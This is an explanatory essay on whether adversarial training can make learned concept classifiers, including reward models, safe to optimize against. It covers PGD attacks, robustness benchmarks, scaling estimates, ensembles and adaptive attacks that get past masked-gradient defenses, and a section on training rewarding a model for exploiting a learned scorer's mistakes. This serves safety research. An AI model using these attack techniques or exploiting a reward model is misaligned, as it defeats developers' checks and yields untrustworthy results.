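# Whether adversarial training can make concept classifiers safe to optimize against

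## What it means to optimize against a learned concept

A concept classifier is a learned model that scores how well an input fits a human concept, such as "dog", "injury" or "good answer". Engineers build one by collecting examples that people have labelled, then adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its scores agree with the labels. On ordinary inputs, the scores closely match the labels people would give. Photo libraries use such models to sort pictures, and chatbot developers use them to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

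A classifier that usually agrees with people about a concept can fail badly when an optimizer searches for inputs with high scores. A program that adjusts the pixels of an image to raise its "dog" score may produce an image that scores higher than real photographs of dogs but that nobody would call a dog. Such an input is a false positive, meaning that the classifier accepts it as an instance of the concept but informed people would not. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to prevent this failure, mostly through adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs that an attacker has made as hard as possible for it to classify correctly. If that worked well enough, one could use a powerful optimizer to maximize the score and trust the result.

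### Adversarial examples and the budget

Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from studying a narrower one, adversarial examples. Goodfellow (2018) traces the term to a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who changed ordinary images imperceptibly until a network consistently misclassified them. They used the same method that trains networks, which computes a gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. An attacker instead computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts them to increase the error.

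An adversarial example is an input made so that a model misjudges it while people judge it correctly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) points out that no program can check the second condition. A program can search for inputs on which the model's error is large, but a person has to judge whether an altered picture of a bird still looks like a bird.

Researchers get around this by allowing only changes so small that the right answer should stay the same. Carlini (2018) gives the usual recipe: maximize the loss, a measure of how wrong the network is on an input for a given label, while keeping the change below a threshold. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

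maximize L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x is the original image, y its correct label, f the classifier and L the loss. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every pixel's change, add the squares, take the root. The number ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice for small images is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, or 8 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness.

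The norm of a change to an image is only a rough measure of how much the change alters the image's meaning. Goodfellow (2016) showed three changes to a clean example, all with an L2 norm of 3.96. One turned the image into a member of a different class, a random one left the class unchanged, and one turned the image into rubbish that belonged to no class. If the limit on the norm is large enough, any image can be turned into any other, so the limit no longer keeps changes small. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, the largest possible L2 distance is about 388. Davis puts the typical distance between two pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at about 130.

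The budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes attackers who have only a general idea of how the classifier works (black box), those who can query it (gray box) and those who have its parameters and source code (white box). FAR.AI advises against relying on secrecy, because human researchers have already succeeded at many black-box attacks.

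### Reading, filtering and maximizing

How much this matters depends on how people use a classifier's score. Suppose a photo library uses a classifier only to label the pictures its users upload. Those pictures would be the same if the classifier did not exist, so its error rate on a fair test sample is a good forecast of its error rate in use.

Filtering uses the classifier to score candidates from a source and discards those below a threshold before they reach the user. Some false positives get through, at a rate that depends on the source and the threshold. Filtering does not raise that rate as long as the source does not respond to the filter.

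A classifier's score becomes an optimization target when a search generates candidates to raise it and keeps the best one. The optimization pressure on the classifier is how strongly the search selects for a high score, whether by trying many candidates or by following gradients.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a "helper" model that assists developers in training or checking a main model. If the helper's score is the training signal, training directly rewards the main model for exploiting the helper's mistakes. Using the helper only for evaluation removes this direct incentive, but some pressure returns if developers abort a training run or change its settings because of a bad evaluation. Researchers who use the same test set too often face the same problem. FAR.AI rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward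 model (a model that scores another model's outputs to train it) and as low to medium for auditing tools, and describes these ratings as subjective.

### Local robustness and target safety

Two properties are easy to run together here, and most of the confusion about adversarial training comes from doing so.

A classifier f is locally robust at a labelled example (x, y) if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Benchmarks measure this kind of robustness, which covers only the neighbourhood of examples that people have labelled.

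A classifier has target safety with respect to an optimizer if every high-scoring input the optimizer can reach is an instance of the concept. Let R be the set of inputs the optimizer can reach, s the score, τ the threshold for a high score, and C the set of true instances. Target safety requires every x in R with s(x) ≥ τ to belong to C. The definition does not use an ε or a list of labelled examples.

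The neighbourhoods covered by local robustness are tiny. A 32 by 32 image with three colour channels consists of 3,072 numbers, so an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around it fills at most (16/255)^3072 of the space of possible images, or roughly one part in 10^3694. The balls around fifty thousand labelled images together cover less than one part in 10^3689. Volume exaggerates the gap, since nearly all of that space is static that no sensible classifier should accept. But an optimizer that can set every pixel can produce images outside these neighbourhoods, where local robustness does not constrain the classifier's output.

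Target safety does not imply local robustness either. Suppose a scorer accepts exactly one hundred hand-checked photographs of dogs and rejects everything else. Maximizing its score always yields a photograph of a dog, but changing one pixel of an accepted photograph makes the scorer reject it, so it has almost no local robustness. It is also nearly useless, because people want a scorer that is safe to maximize and also accepts good things nobody has seen yet.

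#### A linear scorer

The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results: s(x) = w·x + b. Suppose it has 3,072 weights, each either 0.02 or −0.02, and an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (about 0.031). The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.02 × 0.031, or about 0.0006, to the score, but together they add about 1.9. If the score is the log-odds of "dog", that is enough to raise the probability from 27% to 72%. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.035.

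This is the explanation that Goodfellow and two co-authors proposed in 2014 for why invisible changes have such large effects. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Summary Goodfellow et al. Explaining Adversarial Examples* (2020), the change in activation grows with the size of the input. With the same weights, a 224 by 224 image would give a swing of about 94. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) calls the link to linear behaviour a widely held belief, and shows that adversarial training of a linear model amounts to shifting the data relative to the loss. With labels y of +1 or −1, the most an attacker can subtract from the margin y(w·x + b) is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1.9 here. Adversarial training therefore trains the classifier to put every labelled image on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1.9.

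Even if adversarial training makes the scorer locally robust at every labelled example, maximizing the score with no limit on how far the image can change produces an image with every positive-weight pixel fully on and every negative-weight pixel fully off. This image scores about 31 above a plain grey one, which is sixteen times the margin that training secured. It is a map of the signs of the weights, so it doesn't show a dog unless those signs happen to draw one. Making the weights smaller doesn't help, because halving them all halves the difference in score but leaves the same image scoring highest.

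Deep networks are not linear, so this shows only that local robustness does not guarantee sensible images where a network's score peaks. A deep network could still be locally robust and have sensible images at its peaks.

#### A search by sampling

The problem can arise even without gradients. Suppose a generator proposes candidates at random, and one in a million is a false positive. A search through 1,000 candidates encounters at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000, or about 0.1%. The probability rises to 63% for a million candidates and above 99.99% for ten million, where the expected number of false positives is ten. The classifier is the same in each case, and a test on a few thousand samples would very likely have found no false positives.

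An optimizer that encounters a false positive won't necessarily select it. Suppose that, out of ten million candidates, a classifier accepts 100,000 real dogs and ten impostors, which are non-dogs it mistakes for dogs. Someone who picks at random among the accepted candidates gets an impostor about one time in 10,000. Picking the top scorer carries the same odds if the impostors' scores are distributed like the dogs' scores. But if the quirk that gets an impostor accepted also pushes its score above anything a real dog can reach, picking the top scorer returns an impostor every time. The outcome therefore depends on the extreme upper end of the score distribution, about which accuracy figures provide almost no information.

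The rarity of failures hardly protects a classifier when the optimizer can follow gradients. In the linear example, the chance that random signs would match the attacker's pattern on all 3,072 pixels is about one in 10^925, but a single gradient calculation gives the pattern. Goodfellow also notes that a real attacker can search for one input that causes a mistake and then send it every time.

### The 2018 exchange

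The question in its present form comes from an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The argument was prompted by Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's plan for building capable and trustworthy AI systems through repeated rounds of training. The FAQ lists worst-case guarantees, including robustness to adversarial inputs, among the plan's open problems.

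In a comment that Davis quotes at length, Yudkowsky named this as one of two critical points of disagreement. He predicted that a function trained on human labels by gradient descent would mostly conform to the labels but have "weird squiggles", which are inputs that look typical of the training data but that the function labels differently from how people intended. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He also did not expect Ian Goodfellow, whose work had made adversarial examples a research field, to have produced a competitive learning method without them by the time anyone was trying to build general AI, though he would have been happy to see Goodfellow get a billion dollars to try.

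Christiano replied that the most reasonable guess was that classifying every perturbation of natural images correctly requires a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With a large enough network and enough data, adversarial training would probably work. Christiano then asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano and Yudkowsky were making slightly different predictions. Christiano's, about "perturbations of natural images", concerns local robustness. Yudkowsky worried about target safety, because a system under heavy optimization would routinely produce strange inputs. Christiano could be right about local robustness while target safety remains an open question.

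Christiano's answer to the second worry was to keep training on the strange inputs the system actually generates. Christiano agreed that there is no reason to expect a model trained only on normal inputs to behave well on strange ones, but argued that the model can learn to handle them if they go back into training, provided that no single mistake along the way is irreparable. To avoid irreparable mistakes, Christiano hoped the model could stay well clear of anything irreversibly destructive, which would require less than an exact copy of the human concept. Later in the discussion, Christiano also conceded that nobody can do adversarial training so perfectly that it finds every mistake a model makes.

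Earlier that year, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had proved that even in a simple model of the data, learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, whatever the training algorithm or type of classifier. This result fits Christiano's guess that robustness takes more data, and suggests how much more it might take.

### Faces, and what they leave open

Four years later, Grace (2022) made a different kind of argument that seemed to favour the optimists, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Yudkowsky had long held that human value is fragile, in that leaving out a single component, such as our dislike of boredom, could make an otherwise well-specified future worthless. Grace observed that one could say the same of human faces, since a face without a nose is not much of a face. Yet image generators trained on photographs do not leave out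 noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated people looked blatantly wrong, though Grace did once see one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. On this view, a system that learns from examples avoids both mistakes, and may learn our values about as well as it learns faces.

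I find no fault in the observation about faces; the trouble is in what it licenses.

Davis accepts that learning from data makes errors like the missing nose less likely, but replies that another kind of error remains. A function that judges actions correctly on virtually all natural inputs is still unsafe if it drives an "enormous search for unnatural (highly optimized) inputs". A model can draw good faces by producing images like its training samples, but this is no evidence about what a search for the highest possible face score would find, because that search moves away from those samples.

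Sampling is harder to distinguish from searching when people ask a generator for something rare. A commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that sampling only from outcomes with an extremely high reward is, in theory, the same as optimizing. The commenter gave the example of a video game in which random button presses have less than one chance in a googol (10^100) of beating the first serious opponent. A model trained on a million random games will have no wins in its training data, so it will learn almost nothing about what winning looks like. Davis replied that optimists would point out that, in practice, image generators do well when asked for pictures that cannot have been in their training data. Both points seem right. Generators can extrapolate beyond their training data to some extent, but no theorem establishes how far.

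Davis was tentatively hopeful, judging from later experiments on robust image classifiers and human perception that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible. Another commenter doubted that the method would carry over, for a reason that goes back to the two definitions. Adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each attacked input. With a small perturbation budget, each attacked image keeps its original label, because an image within ε of a dog image still shows a dog. If an optimizer can reach any input, someone has to label the strange ones individually, which is slow and expensive, and the labellers may themselves be fooled by adversarial examples.

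## Adversarial training and the robustness it has reached on image benchmarks

Adversarial training took its standard form in 2017, the year before Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing a network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

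where E is the average over labelled images (x, y). The inner maximization is the attacker's problem from the previous section: find the change within the budget that hurts the network most. The outer minimization is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked version of each image instead of the original. If training drove this average close to zero, almost no change within the budget could fool the network on those images, whatever method the attacker used. Earlier defenses had mostly aimed at particular attacks and offered no such guarantee.

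Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network. For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L) ).

If a pixel has brightness 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the budget is 8 levels, the attacker can set it anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 105. It then computes the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to every pixel and moves each pixel by a fixed amount α, here 2 levels, in whichever direction raises the loss. If that direction is up, the pixel goes to 107 and then to 109, which is over the limit, so the projection Π puts it back to 108. In training on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the attack took seven of these steps, enough to move a pixel 14 levels, nearly the full width of its range. After the last step,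 the training program computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at mediocre attacks, which could leave a network trained against it able to resist only those. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated worse points might exist that such attacks would not find. Attacks that need less computation did not work as substitutes. When they trained against a one-step attack that could make large changes to the image, the network learned to recognise the narrow set of changes that attack makes and had no resistance to PGD.

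In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2018), the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classified 89.3% correctly under a PGD attack with a much larger limit of 0.3 on the same scale.

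### The price in computation and accuracy

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured training compute in forward passes, where one pass means running the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes about 3 passes. A step with a ten-step attack takes about 27, including 20 for the attack. Adversarial training therefore uses about nine times as much compute per step, and it also needs more data.

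Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 adversarially trained networks. They averaged 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points below on ImageNet at 4/255. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The most robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

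### What the network stops relying on

Training a network to resist tiny changes makes it worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that this happens because the network gives up information that does predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is also positive, where δ is the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature is one that tends to agree with the label only when the images are not attacked.

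Suppose that the dog photographs in some collection carry a faint pattern averaging 2 brightness levels, and that the cat photographs carry its reverse. A network can use this pattern to tell dogs from cats, though no person would see it. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can push the reading for a dog from +2 to −6, which indicates a cat. The same attacker can only shrink a 60-level difference between a dark nose and a pale muzzle to 44. Ordinary training uses both cues because both lower the loss. Under adversarial training, relying on the faint pattern raises the loss, so the network learns to ignore it and loses whatever accuracy it provided.

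Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by training a network only on adversarial examples. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". A new network trained on them still scored 63.3% on the normal test set with normal labels, where guessing would give 10%.

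In a second, more striking version of the experiment, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that every image of one class received the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would have learned this rule and got almost all of the normal test set wrong, but the trained network got 43.7% of it right. In the training images, only the small alterations contained cues to the right answers, and those cues also worked on unaltered photographs.

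They also built a new training set by starting from unrelated photographs and adjusting the pixels until an adversarially trained network's internal features matched those it computed for each original training image. Ordinary training on these new images produced a network with considerable robustness. When they used a standard network to create the images instead, the resulting network had almost none. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, and a different training algorithm would not remove it on its own.

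Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. They cite work by Gabriel Goh, who found that a small amount of visible information leaks into the random-label version, and by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs", and they seem to be blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

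Even if reliance on faint but real patterns only partly explains adversarial examples, it matters to anyone who wants to maximize a classifier's score. More labelled photographs would fix errors caused by having too few examples, but they would not remove a faint pattern that really does accompany dogs. An optimizer that maximizes the "dog" score can strengthen that pattern and leave out the dog. Adversarial training teaches the classifier, as labels alone do not, to ignore changes below a certain size. But this covers only cues that an attacker can reverse within that limit, so training against changes of up to 8 pixel levels would not remove a misleading cue of 20 levels.

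### How researchers measure robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may make the network misclassify more of them (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). For example, the accuracy of the network from 2017 was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

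To make results comparable, most researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. Some use gradients, including improved versions of PGD, and one is a black-box attack that does not need them. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a specific defense, and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. This precaution is sensible because many defenses with impressive scores later failed against attacks built for them.

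AutoAttack is strong, but stronger attacks are possible. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembled sets of attacks from a larger pool and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 defenses. For changes measured by the L∞ norm, these sets did at least as well as AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13 when judged over the whole range of budgets instead of a single one. Model rankings also depended heavily on the chosen budget. On ImageNet, changing it moved all ten models compared by at least two places.

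The score is also an average, while an optimizer searches for the worst case. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) picked training images that were already close to a class boundary, relabeled them with the runner-up class, and trained the network adversarially on the result. Among the relabeled images that the network had learned, a change within the perturbation budget switched 91.10% back to their original class. A comparable attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Because the new labels were false, they should be easier to reverse than true ones, so the 91% is a poor guide to how often real photographs fail. It does show that a network with a respectable average can be much weaker on some images.

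### From zero to three quarters

A standard network tested by Salvatore and colleagues had 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, meaning that AutoAttack found a successful change for every test image. By October 2020, an adversarially trained network had reached about 66%. Two networks from 2023 passed 70% with the help of tens of millions of synthetic training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised that to 75.28% without retraining, by adding an operation after the network's activation functions. The operation suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average, which removes much of an attacker's effect but little of the useful signal.

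On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, attacks are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained networks tested on the same 1,000 images. The best of them, a Swin-L network with 197 million parameters, reaches 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 79.7% on clean images. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about three points either way. The leaderboard's top ImageNet entry, a Swin-L network with the MeanSparse operation added, reaches 62.12%.

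| Network | Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (Salvatore and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (PGD only) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ResNet-101, 45 million parameters (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
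| ViT-B/16, 87 million (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L, 198 million (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L, 197 million (Reznik and colleagues) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have slowed, from about 20 percentage points in the first three years after 2017 to about 9 in the next four. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024.

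A later paper, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), reports a higher score of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at the same budget for a network that adds randomness to its computation and uses no adversarial training. Because randomness makes gradients noisy, the test used a variant of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 runs. Scores from that variant are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, and other groups have had little time to attack this new defense.

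### How far scale would go

Whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap is something researchers can estimate. Bartoldson and colleagues did so in 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the generator that made the images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For a hypothetical generator whose images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, it is

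L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink with scale and the last does not. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. With unlimited N and D the loss is 0.48, which gives a ceiling of about 90%. Imperfect images lower it. For one of the better real generators in the study, the constant rises to 0.56 and the ceiling drops to about 84%.

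Because the exponents are small, even modest gains in accuracy take far more computation. For 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the formula gives an accuracy of about 74%. Halving both of the terms that shrink with scale raises accuracy to about 82%, but takes about 18 times the parameters and 20 times the images, or some 370 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024.

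The formula has predicted well within its range. It indicated that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data used to train them, and a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images with the same total computation did beat a 267-million-parameter predecessor by about one point. Scaling up in the same way produced the record of 73.71%. But that run used a little over 10^21 operations, so the 10^30 estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that nobody finds a better training method or network design.

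#### Images that people also misjudge

A ceiling of 90% would be odd if people could classify every attacked image, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify each one. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on a wrong class, because the attack had changed the image into a recognisable example of something else. The remaining invalid images did not clearly show anything.

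If people would correctly classify every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's ceiling. The agreement may be partly luck, since there were only three raters, all from the research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so the figure does not measure how people would perform against an attack designed for them.

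The finding undermines the benchmark's assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the right answer. On 32 by 32 images it sometimes does, and the benchmark then counts a network's answer as wrong even though people would give the same one. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. These images account for about a quarter of the network's errors. The other 1,902 errors are on images whose correct class at least some of the raters could see.

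#### Christiano's guess

The first half of Christiano's 2018 guess, that robustness takes a larger network and more data, has held up well. Mądry and colleagues had already found that a very small network trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although the same network learned successfully with ordinary training. On ImageNet, the two largest networks in the table are also the most robust, though their training recipes differ somewhat. The scaling study found that robust accuracy rises smoothly with network size and data over a wide range, and that size and data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good.

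The second half, that adversarial training would probably work given enough of both, is still open, but the results are discouraging in practice. After nearly a decade of work, the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about one test image in four, although the benchmark has only ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. Each halving of the reducible loss seems to require hundreds of times more computation. The predicted ceiling does not refute Christiano, since much of the error remaining there may come from images that no classifier ought to get "right". These results also do not refute Yudkowsky's forecast that realistic amounts of computing would leave some squiggles behind.

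### At the edge of the budget and beyond

Adversarial training has made image classifiers more robust on images close to labelled photographs. Attackers who know a network's parameters could once change its answer on every image, but they now fail on most of them.

An optimizer is a harder test than the benchmark, even if it searches only near the benchmark's photographs. It can start from any of them, so it needs only one of the 1,902 valid images on which the network of Bartoldson and colleagues failed. Each of these images is a false positive for some class, but not necessarily a high-scoring one, which offers some protection. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust CIFAR-10 networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident even when they are right.

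The evidence is mixed for attacks just outside the training budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. Some fall was inevitable, since an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square. The same network's accuracy fell more gradually under L2 attacks, which it had not been trained against. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that the L2 attacks which eventually succeeded often changed the digit itself, for instance by erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

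Salvatore and colleagues tested how 18 networks of varying robustness classify images far from any photograph. They started from random static and followed the gradient until a network assigned a given class more than 90% confidence. Even the most robust networks confidently assigned enormous numbers of images to classes that no person would choose for them, with partial exceptions for a few classes.

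## Ensembles and the record of defenses under stronger attackers

The best adversarially trained network still fails on about one CIFAR-10 image in four, and combining several networks looks like an easy way to catch the failures. An ensemble is a group of classifiers with a rule for combining their scores into one. If five networks each wrongly accept 1% of non-dogs, and their mistakes are independent, all five will accept the same non-dog only about once in 10 billion.

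An ensemble's resistance to attack depends heavily on how it combines its networks' scores. Suppose each of five networks outputs the log-odds that an image shows a dog, with anything above zero counting as "dog". A patch of static that happens to fool one network scores +20 on that network and −3 on the other four. An ensemble that averages the scores gets +1.6 and accepts the static, while one that takes the minimum gets −3 and rejects it. But taking the minimum also rejects more real dogs. A photograph of a dog that scores 4 on four networks and −1 on the fifth passes the average and fails the minimum. If each network wrongly rejects 5% of real dogs, independently of the others, the minimum of five rejects about 23% of them.

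### Why classifiers fail together

The figure of one in 10 billion applies to non-dog images chosen at random, and an optimizer does not choose its inputs at random. A single image can fool ten linear scorers like the one in the first section, even if each has its own random pattern of positive and negative weights. If an attacker moves each pixel by 8/255 in whichever direction raises most of the ten scores, every score rises by about 0.47, a quarter of the 1.9 that a change of the same size can add when attacking one scorer alone. With no limit on the change, the same pattern scores about 7.6 higher than a plain grey image on each scorer, enough to raise a probability of 50% above 99.9%.

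Real networks often share weaknesses. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes inputs made to fool one network that also fooled networks with other training data or architectures, and even classifiers built with other learning algorithms. Researchers call this transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much vulnerability two networks share. They looked for changes to images of handwritten digits, at right angles to one another, that each fooled a first network. They found 44 per image on average, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of these changes fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. A pair of convolutional networks shared only about two such changes per image, but mixtures still fooled the first 80% of the time and the second 63%.

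The same experiments suggest that this happens because networks trained on the same task have nearly the same boundaries between classes. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from a typical image to either one, so a change that moves an image slightly past one model's boundary usually crosses the other's as well. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learn faint patterns that really are in the photographs, so two networks trained on the same photographs would tend to learn the same patterns.

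Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the digit data on which they did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared attacks on separately trained ImageNet networks and found that one-step attacks transferred best and an iterative attack worst, perhaps because the attacks best at fooling one network depend more on its peculiarities. Changes aimed at one wrong class also transfer less than changes that only have to cause some error. This is mildly good news for concept classifiers, since an optimizer that raises a "dog" score is aiming at one class. But attackers got around this limit by optimizing against several networks at once, which is also what maximizing an ensemble's combined score does.

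### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many defenses, including several ensembles, scored well because the attacks used to test them missed adversarial examples that still existed. A defense causes gradient masking when it makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD, the standard iterative attack, has no direction to follow.

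An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it. Because the rounded image looks much like the original, the attacker can run the full defense but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack over many steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method, along with ways to handle two other kinds of masking. For example, when a defense adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Both are adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed for the specific defense they target.

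Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, and accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the four tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and one of them, the network of Mądry and colleagues, still had 47% accuracy.

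The same work listed warning signs of masking, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and accuracy that stays above zero when the attacker can change the image without limit. Researchers began to use the list to test whether a defense was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases of masking.

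By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included their own adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defenses to cover a range of ideas and circumvented all of them. They kept all their original choices in the final paper, so the result does not come from leaving out defenses that they failed to break.

Three of the thirteen were ensembles. In one, each network answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the pattern of answers identifies the class. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at 8/255, and nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by half its full range. A change that large can turn any picture grey, so the original attacks must have been failing. A chain of logarithms had made the gradient numerically unstable. An attack that bypassed the logarithms and made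 repeated attempts cut accuracy to below 5%.

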